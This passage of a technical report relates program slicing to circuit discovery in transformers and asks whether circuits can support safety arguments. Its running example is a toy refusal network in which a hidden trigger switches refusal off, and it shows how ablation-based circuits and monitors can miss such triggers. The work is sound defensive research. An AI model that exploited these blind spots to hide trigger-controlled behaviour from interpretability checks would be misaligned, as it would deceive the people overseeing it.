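The slicing papers don't discuss neural networks, and the correspondences below are new to this report. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is directly data-dependent only on the inputs whose weights are not zero. Ordinary training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero.

When the criterion is the next-token logits of GPT-2 small, the static slice contains all 32,491 edges. The logits depend on the residual stream, and every head and MLP adds to that stream, so the first round of the search brings in all 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The second round brings in every edge between them. ACDC's circuit for predicting later years has 68 edges. The other edges have small effects on the test prompts, but the model's structure gives no reason to think that any of them has no effect.

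A dense transformer does have some exact independence:

- Causal masking prevents any position in the text from receiving information from later positions.
- Within one pass, no component depends on a later layer. It follows that the last MLP's output at earlier positions can't affect the next token.
- A token's logit doesn't use the unembedding weights of other tokens. Its probability does, because the softmax function that turns logits into probabilities divides by a sum over all of them.

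None of this removes a single head or MLP from the slice.

Exactly zero weights would remove more, were it not for layer normalisation. Before a head or MLP uses the residual stream, the model rescales the whole vector, in GPT-2 by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Many newer models use a simpler version called RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square. Suppose the stream has four channels with values (3, 4, 0, 0). The root mean square is 2.5, so a neuron that uses only the first channel receives 3 / 2.5 = 1.2. If some other component now writes 12 to the third channel, the root mean square rises to 6.5 and the neuron receives 0.46. Its weight on the third channel is zero, but its input has fallen by more than half. Through normalisation, every component depends on everything that earlier components wrote to the stream at that position.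 (An experiment that freezes the divisor comes up later, with circuits that reach the right output by a different mechanism.)

### What counts as a branch

A dense transformer runs every component on every input, so a single pass has no control dependence in the strict sense. But several parts of the network behave somewhat like branches.

A ReLU gives the same result as `if z > 0 then r := z else r := 0`. When the neuron is off, its output is exactly zero, so deleting it would change nothing on that input. The network's output can still depend on whatever switched the neuron off. In the toy refusal network, the trigger switches off the refusal unit on the harmful input, so the output depends on the trigger even though the unit contributes nothing. A static slice has to keep both the unit and the trigger. GPT-2's neurons match the if-statement less closely because they use a smooth function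 called GELU in place of ReLU. With an input of −2, a GELU neuron outputs about −0.045 instead of zero.

An attention head's output depends on every position the mask doesn't exclude, because the head takes a weighted average over positions and softmax gives each of them a positive weight. A position with a weight of 0.001 still adds a thousandth of its value vector to the output, which would be noticeable if the vector were large enough. Raising the score of one position also lowers the weights of all the others.

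Mixture-of-experts models have real branches. Each layer contains several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, so the others can't affect that layer's output for that token. A static slice must still include every expert that some input could select. Gao and colleagues class these models as weight-dense because almost all their weights are nonzero. Routing also makes ablation riskier, because a small change in the residual stream can reverse the order of two router scores and cause a different expert to run.

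| Part of the network | Counterpart in a program | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weight | data dependence | exact, though the effect may be tiny |
| Zero weight or causal mask | no direct dependence | exact, but normalisation can create an indirect one |
| Layer normalisation | data dependence on the whole stream | exact |
| ReLU that is off | branch not taken | same result, but the neuron still runs |
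| Attention weight near zero | branch not taken | loose, because something always gets through |
| Expert routing | branch | exact |
| Sampled token | input to the next pass, and test of a loop | exact |

### From single tokens to whole answers

The last row of the table has the largest consequences. A language model writes an answer one token at a time. After each pass, a sampling procedure picks a token from the model's output distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The chosen token becomes input to every later pass. It also determines whether the loop continues, because a special token ends the answer. If the model can use tools, the tokens it writes determine whether an outside program runs.

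Sampling also makes earlier layers depend on later ones, which doesn't happen within a single forward pass. The first layer at a new position depends on the new token, which depends on the last layer at the previous position.

When a procedure picks a token, a tiny numerical error can lead to a completely different text. Suppose the procedure always picks the token with the highest logit, and the model's top two logits are 5.00 and 4.98. A circuit that is accurate to within 0.03 on each could rank them the other way round. The model and the circuit would then be continuing different texts, and a tolerance that compares them on the same input doesn't limit how much the rest of their answers differ.

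Small rates of disagreement add up quickly. If the circuit and the model pick different tokens 0.1 percent of the time, independently at each step, the chance that a 1,000-token answer diverges somewhere is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

To bring the share of answers that diverge below 1 percent, the rate of disagreement would have to be about 1 in 100,000. This assumes that disagreements are independent, which is probably wrong. They should cluster where the model's top choices have nearly equal probability, so fewer answers would diverge. Many divergences would also be harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms. But a disagreement about the first word of a reply to a dangerous request could determine the rest of the reply.

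Claims about single tokens can still be combined into a claim about whole answers. Let *D* contain the starting prompts and every continuation that the model could write. If the model never picks a forbidden token after any text in *D*, no answer contains one. The transfer rule can support each step if the tolerance holds on the texts that the model would write. Tests on texts that the circuit would write don't establish this. However, *D* is now vastly larger than the set of prompts, which makes the claim harder to support.

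Random sampling from all tokens can produce any text, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. Any claim that the model never writes a particular text is then false, so the developer has to exclude unlikely tokens, always pick the most likely one, or settle for a claim about probabilities.

### Networks trained with sparse weights

If nonzero weights make static slices so large, one remedy is to train networks with few of them. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They compared circuits for 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in Python code. The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text about equally well.

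That is a large reduction, but it comes from pruning, not static slicing. The circuit for closing strings leaves out most of its components' 41 edges. The components for tracking whether a variable is a set or a string have 100 edges. For counting how deeply a list is nested, the six channels in the main circuit have 283 edges, and components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. A static slicer would have to trace a circuit without any task data. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that this could be done for the string-closing circuit, but they expect it to be difficult for the other two.

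A rough calculation supports their caution. They kept at least four nonzero weights for every neuron and attention channel so that none would go dead. If every node had four inputs, a backward search could reach 4^8 = 65,536 nodes in eight steps, ignoring overlaps.

The models also contain dependences that a count of nonzero weights leaves out. They use RMSNorm, so each component depends on the whole residual stream. At many points they keep only the largest quarter of the activations and set the rest to zero, so whether one value is kept depends on all the others. A dense table also adds a number to every logit that depends on the most recent token. So under the strict definition, the static slice of a weight-sparse transformer is still close to the whole network. It might be possible to treat the RMSNorm divisor as a free input and check that a property holds for every value it could take.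 This would be sound, though perhaps too pessimistic to prove much.

So the small circuits depend on ablation. Gao and colleagues train a mask to keep as few nodes as possible while holding the task loss to a target of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86 percent for the correct token. This procedure has two weaknesses for a safety argument. It trains the mask for correct answers, so nothing pushes the circuit to reproduce the model's mistakes. After pruning, they also rescale and shift the circuit's logits to improve calibration, a step they say may not be principled. A low task loss is therefore weak evidence that δ, the gap between the circuit's score and the model's, is small.

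They also ran the opposite test, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, and performance collapsed. This shows that the circuit matters for the task, but not that the rest of the model is irrelevant. By their own account, the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, even its condition on supposedly irrelevant nodes was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. (A replication, discussed later, also questions these circuits.)

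Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt performance far more often than they help. That argument is reasonable for ordinary tasks, but it doesn't cover rare triggers. If a neuron's activation is 100 on one token in a million and 0 on all others, its mean is 0.0001. Mean ablation fixes the activation at that value, and the circuit performs just as well on ordinary text. Replacing the activation with random values from training would almost never reveal the neuron's effect either. A static slice would keep the neuron, because its outgoing weights are not zero.

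The best evidence for the circuits is that one of them correctly predicted failures of the full model. In the circuit for nested lists, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this is right, unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested, and a nested list should look flat if it is long enough to dilute the average. Both attacks worked on the unpruned model, and the second also worked on dense models of similar ability. But the circuit is much weaker evidence that no other failures exist.

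*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains single weights without first choosing a task. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights are interpretable, far more than in dense models. Explaining single weights may suit a safety argument better than explaining a circuit for each task, since the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

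Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. They suggest training a sparse model to mirror a dense one on a narrow but important topic, such as refusal or deception, and using it in a safety case. The argument would then need two tolerances, one for differences between the circuit and the sparse model and one for differences between the sparse model and the dense model that people use.

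*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a model with sparse activations and dense weights. The model generates children's stories and has five layers of 8,192 MLP neurons each. At every token, each layer keeps its 8 most active neurons and sets the others to zero. Any neuron could be among the 8 on some input, so the static slice is again nearly the whole network.

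On a single prompt, however, many of the model's MLP neurons can be deleted while leaving the output exactly the same. If the prompt has ten tokens, at most 5 × 8 × 10 = 400 of the 40,960 neurons are ever active. The other 99 percent can be deleted because they already output zero.

Korznikov and colleagues use ablation to reduce a few hundred neurons to a readable circuit. They rank neurons by their effect on the probability of one chosen token, add them to the circuit step by step, and set all others to zero. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gives "eat" a probability of 98.3 percent. A circuit of 11 neurons gives it about 94 percent, which is 95.6 percent of the full model's probability. For 15 of 16 prompts, the circuit reached at least 95 percent of the full model's probability within a limit of 50 neurons. The median size was 12 neurons, and the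 range was 3 to 49. The full model was already confident on every prompt, giving the chosen token a probability above 80 percent.

A small circuit can be sufficient for an output without being the only source of it. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to give "mirror" 96 percent of its original probability. But when Korznikov and colleagues zeroed those three and kept the rest, "mirror" still had about 90 percent of its original probability. If the word had been harmful, disabling the circuit would have done little to prevent it.

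## Circuits found from example prompts

The 11-neuron circuit for "eat" accounts for a single prompt and isn't expected to explain what the model does with a different sentence. Software engineers call this kind of reduction a dynamic slice, which is valid only for the inputs used to compute it. *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Korel and Laski, 1988) introduced the idea for debugging, where a programmer has one failing run to explain and doesn't need to know what happens on other inputs.

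Their definition starts from the trajectory, which is the sequence of instructions that the program executes on an input *x*. The slicing criterion has three parts: the input *x*, one step of the trajectory, and a set of variables *V*. A dynamic slice is any program that results from deleting statements of the original and that, when it runs on *x*,

1. goes through the same steps as the original up to the chosen one, apart from the deleted statements, and
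2. has the same values for the variables in *V* when it gets there.

Weiser's criterion has no *x* in it, because his slices have to work for every input on which the program halts.

Korel and Laski's example is a program of 15 instructions that sorts an array. Suppose the input is 2 and 4, and the programmer asks where the second number in the output came from. The numbers are already in order, so the sorting loop never writes to the second position, and the dynamic slice has only two lines, `input(n, a)` and `output(a)`. This slice is correct by definition, because it gives the right second number for this input, but it contains none of the sorting code. If the input is 4 and 2, the slice prints 2 as the second number, while the original program prints 4. A static slice for the same output keeps all 15 instructions.

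### Why a circuit is a dynamic object

A circuit found by ablation has the same kind of limit, although this comparison doesn't appear in the circuit papers discussed so far. Its criterion consists of a set of prompts, an output quantity and the replacement values for everything outside the circuit, and the search provides evidence only for that combination.

The evidence for a circuit is also weaker than for a dynamic slice, which reproduces the chosen values exactly and keeps every statement whose result a later step in the slice used. A circuit finder can remove a component that later components use. This happens when the component has the same value on every test prompt and ablation replaces it with that value, so the ablation changes nothing.

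Hadad and colleagues pruned small image classifiers by checking sampled inputs, then used a verifier to check whether each circuit stayed within tolerance for all small perturbations of those inputs. Only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits did, depending on the dataset. In a second test, they fixed the inputs and varied the values that replaced the pruned components. Between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed within tolerance. These tests are strict, since one bad point in a continuous region counts as failure, but a safety property requires the same strictness.

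### Dynamic slicing applied to networks

Software engineers have also sliced neural networks directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, present a tool called NNSlicer for image classifiers. Its slicing criterion is a set of input samples and a set of output neurons. Because almost every neuron has some effect on every output, NNSlicer keeps only the neurons and connections with the largest contributions, which it finds in three phases:

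1. Profiling: run all the training data through the network and record each neuron's mean activation.
2. Forward analysis: run the chosen samples and subtract the mean from each activation. Call the difference Δ.
3. Backward analysis: start at the chosen outputs and work back towards the input, assigning a contribution to each connection on the way.

For a neuron *n* that computes a weighted sum, the contribution of its input *i* is

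*C_n* · Δ*y_n* · *w_i* Δ*x_i*,

where *C_n* is the contribution already assigned to *n*, *y_n* is its activation, and *w_i* and *x_i* are the weight and value of the input. NNSlicer passes on only the sign of the result. It ignores the smallest contributions as long as leaving them out changes the neuron by less than a threshold.

One application reduced a ten-class image classifier to a few chosen classes. With 55 percent of the weights removed, the sliced networks were still about 80 percent accurate on the chosen classes, without retraining. They were much less accurate on the other classes. Zhang, Li and colleagues count this as a strength, since the slice gives up what the user doesn't need. But it is the central difficulty for a safety argument, because the inputs of most concern may be ones the user didn't think to include.

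In a more directly relevant experiment, they computed slices for 10,000 normal images and trained a decision tree to predict an image's class from the shape of its slice. They then tested the tree on adversarial images, which contain small changes that cause the network to misclassify them. If the tree's prediction differed from the network's, the system flagged the image. Across 17 kinds of attack, it flagged every adversarial image, and on average 83 percent of the images it flagged were adversarial. So when an attack made the network classify an image as a truck, the slice didn't look like that of a normal truck image. This difference helps detect attacks, but it also means that a slice computed from normal images is a poor guide to what the network does under attack.

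Later work moved towards computing separate slices and combining them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NeuSemSlice*, first ranked the neurons of an image classifier by their contributions over the whole dataset, but the ranking was unreliable. For instance, when they measured contribution by average activation, disabling the neurons ranked between the top 20 and 30 percent hurt accuracy more than disabling those between the top 10 and 20 percent. Ranking neurons separately for each class and then merging the most important ones worked better. They use the merged set to compress and retrain networks, which only requires accuracy to hold up.

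### When the cause is something that didn't run

A dynamic slice can miss a cause even on the input it was made for. *Towards Locating Execution Omission Errors* (Zhang, Tallam and colleagues, 2007) gives an example from the compression program gzip, in which the line that computes whether to save a file's original name contains a mistake.

| Line | Code | Runs? |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | `if (!save_orig_name) save_orig_name = no_name` (should be `!no_name`) | yes |
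| S2 | `flags = 0` | yes |
| S3 | write `DEFLATED` to the next place in the output buffer | yes |
| S4 | `if (save_orig_name)` | yes |
| S5 | switch on `ORIG_NAME` in `flags` | no |
| S6 | write `flags` to the next place in the buffer | yes |
| S7 | `if (save_orig_name)` | yes |
| S8 | write part of the name to the buffer | no |
| S9 | print one place in the buffer | yes |
| S10 | print the following place | yes |

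The mistake in S1 makes `save_orig_name` false, so S5 doesn't run, `flags` stays 0, and S10 prints the wrong value. Tracing back from S10 leads to S6, which wrote the value, S2, which set it to 0, and S3, which determined where in the buffer S6 would write. The dynamic slice is S2, S3, S6 and S10, which omits the faulty line, S1. The slice misses S1 because the test at S4 affected the output by preventing S5 from running, and the tracing follows only statements that ran.

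An older remedy, relevant slicing, adds a further kind of dependence. A use of a variable potentially depends on a test if

1. the test ran before the use,
2. the use is not control dependent on the test,
3. the value that the use received was assigned before the test, and
4. a different assignment could have reached the use if the test had come out the other way.

S6 potentially depends on S4, because S5 could have changed `flags`. S4 uses the variable that S1 set, so S1 enters the slice. Unfortunately, S7 enters too, because S8 writes to the same buffer that S10 prints from, and an analysis of the code can't show that S8 would write to a later place. Such false dependences lead to others. Zhang, Tallam and colleagues also note that if a test runs 100 times and only the last run goes wrong, a relevant slice often includes all 100 runs.

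Their own remedy is to try the other branch and see what happens:

1. Run the program again on the same input.
2. At the suspect test, force the opposite outcome.
3. Find the point in the new run that corresponds to the use in the old one.
4. If that point is missing, or now depends on the test through a chain of data and control dependences, record a dependence.

Forcing S4 to be true makes S5 run and changes the value at S6, so the dependence is real. Forcing S7 to be true doesn't change the value at S10, so S7 stays out of the slice. The third step is the hardest, because a switched branch can start loops or recursive calls, and the same line may run many more times. The method therefore aligns whole regions of the two runs, each made up of a test and everything control dependent on it. If the new run doesn't finish within a time limit, the method assumes there is no dependence, which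 could be wrong.

Errors of this kind may not be common. Zhang, Gupta and Gupta, in *A Study of Effectiveness of Dynamic Slicing in Locating Real Faults*, examined 19 real bugs in widely used programs such as grep, make and gzip. Following data dependences was enough to capture 12 of them, the other 7 also required control dependences, and none required relevant slicing. This result may not carry over to a safety argument about refusals, because nearly all debugging starts from a run that went wrong, and in most such runs the faulty code has executed. The safety argument starts from runs in which the model refused. If a trigger can switch refusal off, the model refused in every one of those runs partly because the trigger was absent.

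### Triggers that no test prompt contains

In the toy refusal network, *r* = ReLU(*s* − *t*) and *y* = *s* − *r*, so the trigger *t* cancels the refusal *r*. A search on prompts without the trigger drops *t*, because *t* is always 0 on those prompts and zero, mean and resampling ablation all replace 0 with 0. NNSlicer would also drop *t* if its training data had no trigger, because the contribution of *t* is a multiple of Δ*t*, which would be 0.

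Both remedies from debugging can also be applied to this network. The equivalent of relevant slicing keeps any component that could have changed the output by taking a different value. This rule restores *t*, because the weight from *t* to *r* is −1. In a dense network, however, it would keep almost every component, as a static slice does.

We can instead switch a branch. On a harmful request without the trigger, *r* is 1 and *y* is 0. Forcing *r* to 0, as if the ReLU were off, raises *y* to 1, so the refusal depends on *r* being on. We then check which of *r*'s inputs, *s* and *t*, could turn it off. Setting *s* to 0 would do so, but would also remove the harmful request. Patching *t* to 1 turns *r* off and keeps the request, and *y* rises from 0 to 1. This patch puts the trigger back in the circuit, even though no prompt contained it.

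The value 1 had to come from outside the test set, and in a real model nobody would know which value to try. A trigger may also have several parts. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be two phrases that switch refusal off only together:

*u* = ReLU(*t*₁ + *t*₂ − 1),  *r* = ReLU(*s* − *u*).

Setting either phrase to 1 on its own leaves *u* at 0, so nothing changes. Forcing *u* to 1 reveals the mechanism immediately, so it is better to switch the internal units as well as the inputs. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and forcing each of them on in turn would take that many runs per prompt, which is feasible. Trying every pair would take about 680 million runs per prompt.

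Forcing a unit on can also produce a state that no text would produce. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ could never occur together, the test would still flag *u*, which would be a false alarm. There may be a great many false alarms, and confirming that an alarm is real requires finding a prompt that turns the unit on.

Researchers can at least record how much each component varied across the test prompts. If a component varied widely and ablating it had no effect, it is probably irrelevant on those prompts. But if it hardly varied, it has not been tested, and a measured effect of zero is no reason to leave it out of the circuit.

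A developer could also leave such components out of the circuit but monitor them. If every ablated component produces exactly its replacement value on some input, the edge rule for ablation implies that the circuit's output on that input equals the model's. In the toy network, the circuit without *t* is exact whenever *t* is 0. So a monitor could check the ablated components while people use the full model, and report any input on which a component's value falls outside the range for which the circuit was tested. In a large model the values would never match exactly, so the developer would need a bound on the combined effect of thousands of small differences.

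### Merging circuits

Merging circuits found from many sets of prompts can fail, though it seems a natural way to recover what circuits from one set leave out. *Unions of Slices are not Slices* (De Lucia, Harman and colleagues, 2003) shows this for program slices with a seven-line program, where the criterion is the final value of `x`.

| Line | Program | In the slice for *n* = 1? | In the slice for *n* = 2? | In the merged slice? |
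|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read(n)` | no | no | no |
| 2 | `x := 1` | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | `y := 2` | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | `if n = 1 then` | no | no | no |
| 5 | `y := 1` | no | no | no |
| 6 | `if y = 2 then` | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | `x := 2` | no | yes | yes |

When *n* is 1, the full program and the first slice both end with `x` equal to 1. When *n* is 2, the full program and the second slice both end with `x` equal to 2. The merged slice ends with `x` equal to 2 in both cases, so it is wrong when *n* is 1, even though the first slice gives the right result for that input.

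The missing line is line 5, which sets `y` to 1 when *n* is 1 and so stops line 7 from overwriting `x`. The first slice doesn't need line 5 because it has no line 7. The second slice has line 7 but doesn't need line 5 either, because line 5 doesn't run when *n* is 2. This is another error of omission, and relevant slicing would repair it here. When *n* is 1, the final `x` potentially depends on the test in line 6. That test uses the value set in line 5, which runs because of line 4. Merging the relevant slices gives back the whole program.

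De Lucia and colleagues credit Robert Hall with noticing the problem earlier, in a more complicated example. His solution, simultaneous dynamic slicing, computes one slice that preserves the program's behaviour on all the chosen inputs. The equivalent for circuits is to search on all the prompts together and check the result on each of them. Most circuit finders pool the prompts but average the scores, so a circuit can score well overall and still fail on individual prompts.

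Static slices can fail in the same way if they satisfy only Weiser's definition. De Lucia and colleagues give an example in which two slices each produce the correct value but their union doesn't. This failure can't occur in programs without procedures if the slicer traced data and control dependences, because a union of such slices contains everything its statements depend on. Circuits lack this guarantee because a circuit finder selects for the correct output rather than a complete set of dependences.

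A network from Hadad and colleagues shows that more prompts wouldn't always help. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

| Component | Computes |
|---|---|
| *v*₁ | *x*₂ |
| *v*₂ and *v*₃ | *x*₁ each |
| *v*₄ and *v*₅ | *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ each |
| *v*₆ | 0 |

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Equal values cancel, so *v*₂ cancels *v*₃, *v*₄ cancels *v*₅, and the output is *x*₂.

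If ablated components are set to 0, the circuit {*v*₁} outputs *x*₂, and the circuit {*v*₂, *v*₄} outputs *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, which is also *x*₂. Both are right on all four inputs, but their union outputs *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₂, which is always 0. If an output of 1 meant harm, the harm would show up in each circuit's output but never in the merged circuit's. Adding correct parts to a correct circuit can therefore make it wrong, unless the test of faithfulness is monotone, a property that rules this out.

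Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing a string and found a circuit for each. The circuit for reversing a string was correct on 96 percent of reversal problems. Its accuracy fell to 10 percent when it was merged with the circuit for repeating a string, and to 45 percent when it was merged with the circuit for swapping the first and last symbols.

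Part of this loss could come from the replacement values, because the merged circuits used the mean activations from the repeating and swapping tasks, not from reversal. But the repeating and swapping circuits kept their own replacement values, and their accuracy also fell, from 86 to 69 percent for repeating and from 94 to 60 percent for swapping. Merging also improved performance on some tasks. The repeating circuit correctly repeated the last symbol of a string 6 percent of the time and the reversal circuit 0 percent, but their union did so 78 percent of the time. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a promising sign that the network is modular. For someone who wants to know what the model does on a particular task, it is a warning that a merged circuit can behave unlike either of its parts.

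### How much circuits change with the prompts

The dependence on examples would matter little if every prompt led to the same circuit. Several recent papers have measured how much circuits vary from prompt to prompt, often with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. The prompts came from several templates, and the circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The paper concludes that there may be no comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in endless ways.

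Low overlap alone doesn't prove that the model computes the answer differently, as the XOR network makes clear. A better test is to take a circuit found on one kind of prompt and run it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this with 32 variants of four tasks in three models. They varied the sentence structure, the number of items or the subject matter, and counted a transfer as failed if faithfulness dropped by more than sampling noise could explain. Out of 136 pairs of variants,

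- 43 transferred in both directions,
- 86 transferred in one direction only, and
- 7 transferred in neither.

In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the contents of one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions, where 1 means a perfect match with the full model, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A researcher who tested only questions about the first object would not have seen this drop.

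Pooling prompts from different tasks can help find a circuit that works on each of them. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with the box questions and searched for a single circuit over both, rather than taking the union of finished circuits. The pooled circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as well as separate circuits of the same size, whereas the arithmetic circuit alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Of the pooled circuit's edges, 15 percent were shared with only the arithmetic circuit, 55 percent with only the box circuit and 28 percent with both. Its high score did not show that it contained two mechanisms, however. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for them and finding a circuit for each group. This can separate the mechanisms that the prompts use, but neither the grouping nor the pooled circuit's score can reveal a mechanism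 that none of the prompts use.

A component's effect can also vary within a single prompt. Korel and Laski treat each execution of an instruction as a separate step, so the third and fourteenth steps can be the same line of code with different effects. Automated circuit finders, by contrast, usually treat a component as equally relevant at every token position. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show that this can make them miss important edges. If an edge has a large positive effect at one position and a large negative effect at another, the sum can be close to zero, and the finder may leave the edge out. It can also leave out an edge with a large effect at a single position in favor of edges with small effects at many positions.

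In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, preventing an edge's scores at different positions from cancelling changed 17.1 percent of the edges ranked in the top 1 percent. Using the same method on a different sample of prompts changed only 3.9 percent. On the task of predicting later years, circuits that distinguish positions were about as faithful with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Scores can also cancel across prompts, which is more worrying. If an edge raises the harm score by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it may determine the outcome on every prompt.

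A circuit looks more stable across prompts when its parts are larger. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found circuits for individual prompts in six tasks and five models. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, a median of 88.6 percent of the parts in a prompt's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's prompts. When the parts were single MLP neurons, the median was 3.9 percent.

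The larger parts were stable mainly because nearly every task uses them. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, at least with the more common of the two methods tested. Such a circuit explains little, but it may still be safer to rely on, because keeping a whole MLP block also keeps any dormant neurons in it, which a neuron-level search on ordinary prompts would discard.

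A circuit's average score on a related task can hide its failure to transfer. In Mondorf and colleagues' string-editing model, most pairs of circuits had an overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuit for copying a string scored 0.64 on the task of swapping the string's first and last symbols, which leaves every symbol in between where it was. On the positions where the two tasks require different outputs, the copying circuit scored 0.01.

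The main contrary evidence comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on copying sequences of tokens, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 circuits they extracted had different edges, even when they repeated the search with equally common tokens. Yet the circuits worked about equally well on all the token groups. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

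The researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these models, the same procedure did detect that the circuits had different functions, so the result for copying isn't just a failure to detect differences. They conclude that the search picks from a family of interchangeable circuits, and that the choice of edges is partly accidental.

This weakens Wu and colleagues' argument from overlap, though chance alone is unlikely to produce two distinct groups that follow the wording of the prompts. It doesn't explain the failed transfers that Rai and colleagues found, because those are differences in what the circuits do. Rare and common tokens apparently require the same computation in a copying task, while a change of sentence structure or position often requires a different one. The copying circuits are interchangeable on the prompts that Bayat Makou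 and colleagues tried, but two circuits can agree on all of those and still differ on a prompt that activates something both of them left out, or that only one of them kept.

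## What faithfulness scores measure and what they miss

Researchers normally report a circuit's faithfulness on a set of test prompts as a single number. Published circuits often score close to the maximum. However, a safety argument depends on the tolerance δ holding on every input in the domain *D*, and none of the common scores measures that.

### Ratios, divergences and areas

Most faithfulness scores start from a measure *m* of how well a network does the task, averaged over the test prompts. In IOI, *m* is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Wang and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They divided the circuit's average *m* by the model's and got 87 percent.

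A circuit with nothing in it may not score zero on *m*, because the replacement values carry information of their own. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore subtract the score of the empty circuit, which is the model with every component ablated:

*F* = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)] / [*m*(model) − *m*(empty)].

If the model averages 3, the circuit 2 and the empty circuit −1, the plain ratio is 67 percent and *F* is 0.75. When *F* is 1, the circuit and the model have the same average. *F* can also be negative, or well above 1 if the circuit's output favors the correct answer more strongly than the model's does.

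Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole next-token distribution instead of two logits. If the model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) and the circuit gives it *q*(*t*), the divergence on one prompt is

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*t*) · log[*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)], summed over all tokens *t*.

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers usually report its average over prompts.

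MIB scores methods for finding circuits, not single circuits, so it runs each method at many circuit sizes. Let *F*(*k*) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion *k* of the edges. The two scores are

CPR = ∫ *F*(*k*) d*k* and CMD = ∫ |1 − *F*(*k*)| d*k*, with *k* running from 0 to 1.

Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for two aims. Some wanted to find the components that help with a task. Others wanted to find every component that affects it, including those that make the model worse, and a safety argument needs this full set. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

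### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed two further criteria. Let *K* be any subset of the circuit's components. The circuit is complete if, for every *K*,

|*m*(circuit without *K*) − *m*(model without *K*)| is small.

A circuit is minimal if, for every component *v* in it, there is some set *K* of its other components such that, once *K* is removed, also removing *v* changes the metric *m* by a large amount. The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads and therefore about 67 million possible subsets, so researchers have to search for revealing ones instead of trying them all.

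Completeness is meant to detect backups. In the children's-story model described earlier, three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but the model still gives the word about 90 percent of its original probability without them. If *K* is all three neurons, removing it leaves nothing of the circuit but hardly changes the model's prediction, so the circuit is faithful but far from complete. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes a related score that compares the effect of removing the circuit with the effect of removing everything.

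A circuit can meet all three criteria (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) and still miss a harm. Suppose a circuit for the toy refusal network, where *r* = ReLU(*s* − *t*) and *y* = *s* − *r*, keeps *s* and *r* but sets the trigger *t* to 0. On harmful requests without the trigger, it matches the model exactly, so it is faithful. It is complete because *t* is 0 in the model too, so the two still match when *s*, *r* or both are removed from each. It is minimal because removing *r* raises *y* from 0 to 1, and then removing *s* lowers *y* back to 0. But when a harmful request includes the trigger, the circuit is safe and the model is not.

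Minimality makes a circuit easier to read, but it may be undesirable in a safety argument. There it is better to keep any component that can't be ruled out as irrelevant, as a program slicer does with statements.

### How far the score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues investigated how much a score reflects the circuit and how much it reflects the way researchers run the test. They identified six choices:

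- the size of the parts, from whole layers down to single neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- the replacement value;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
- whether to start from a normal prompt and remove information, or from a contrasting prompt and restore it;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

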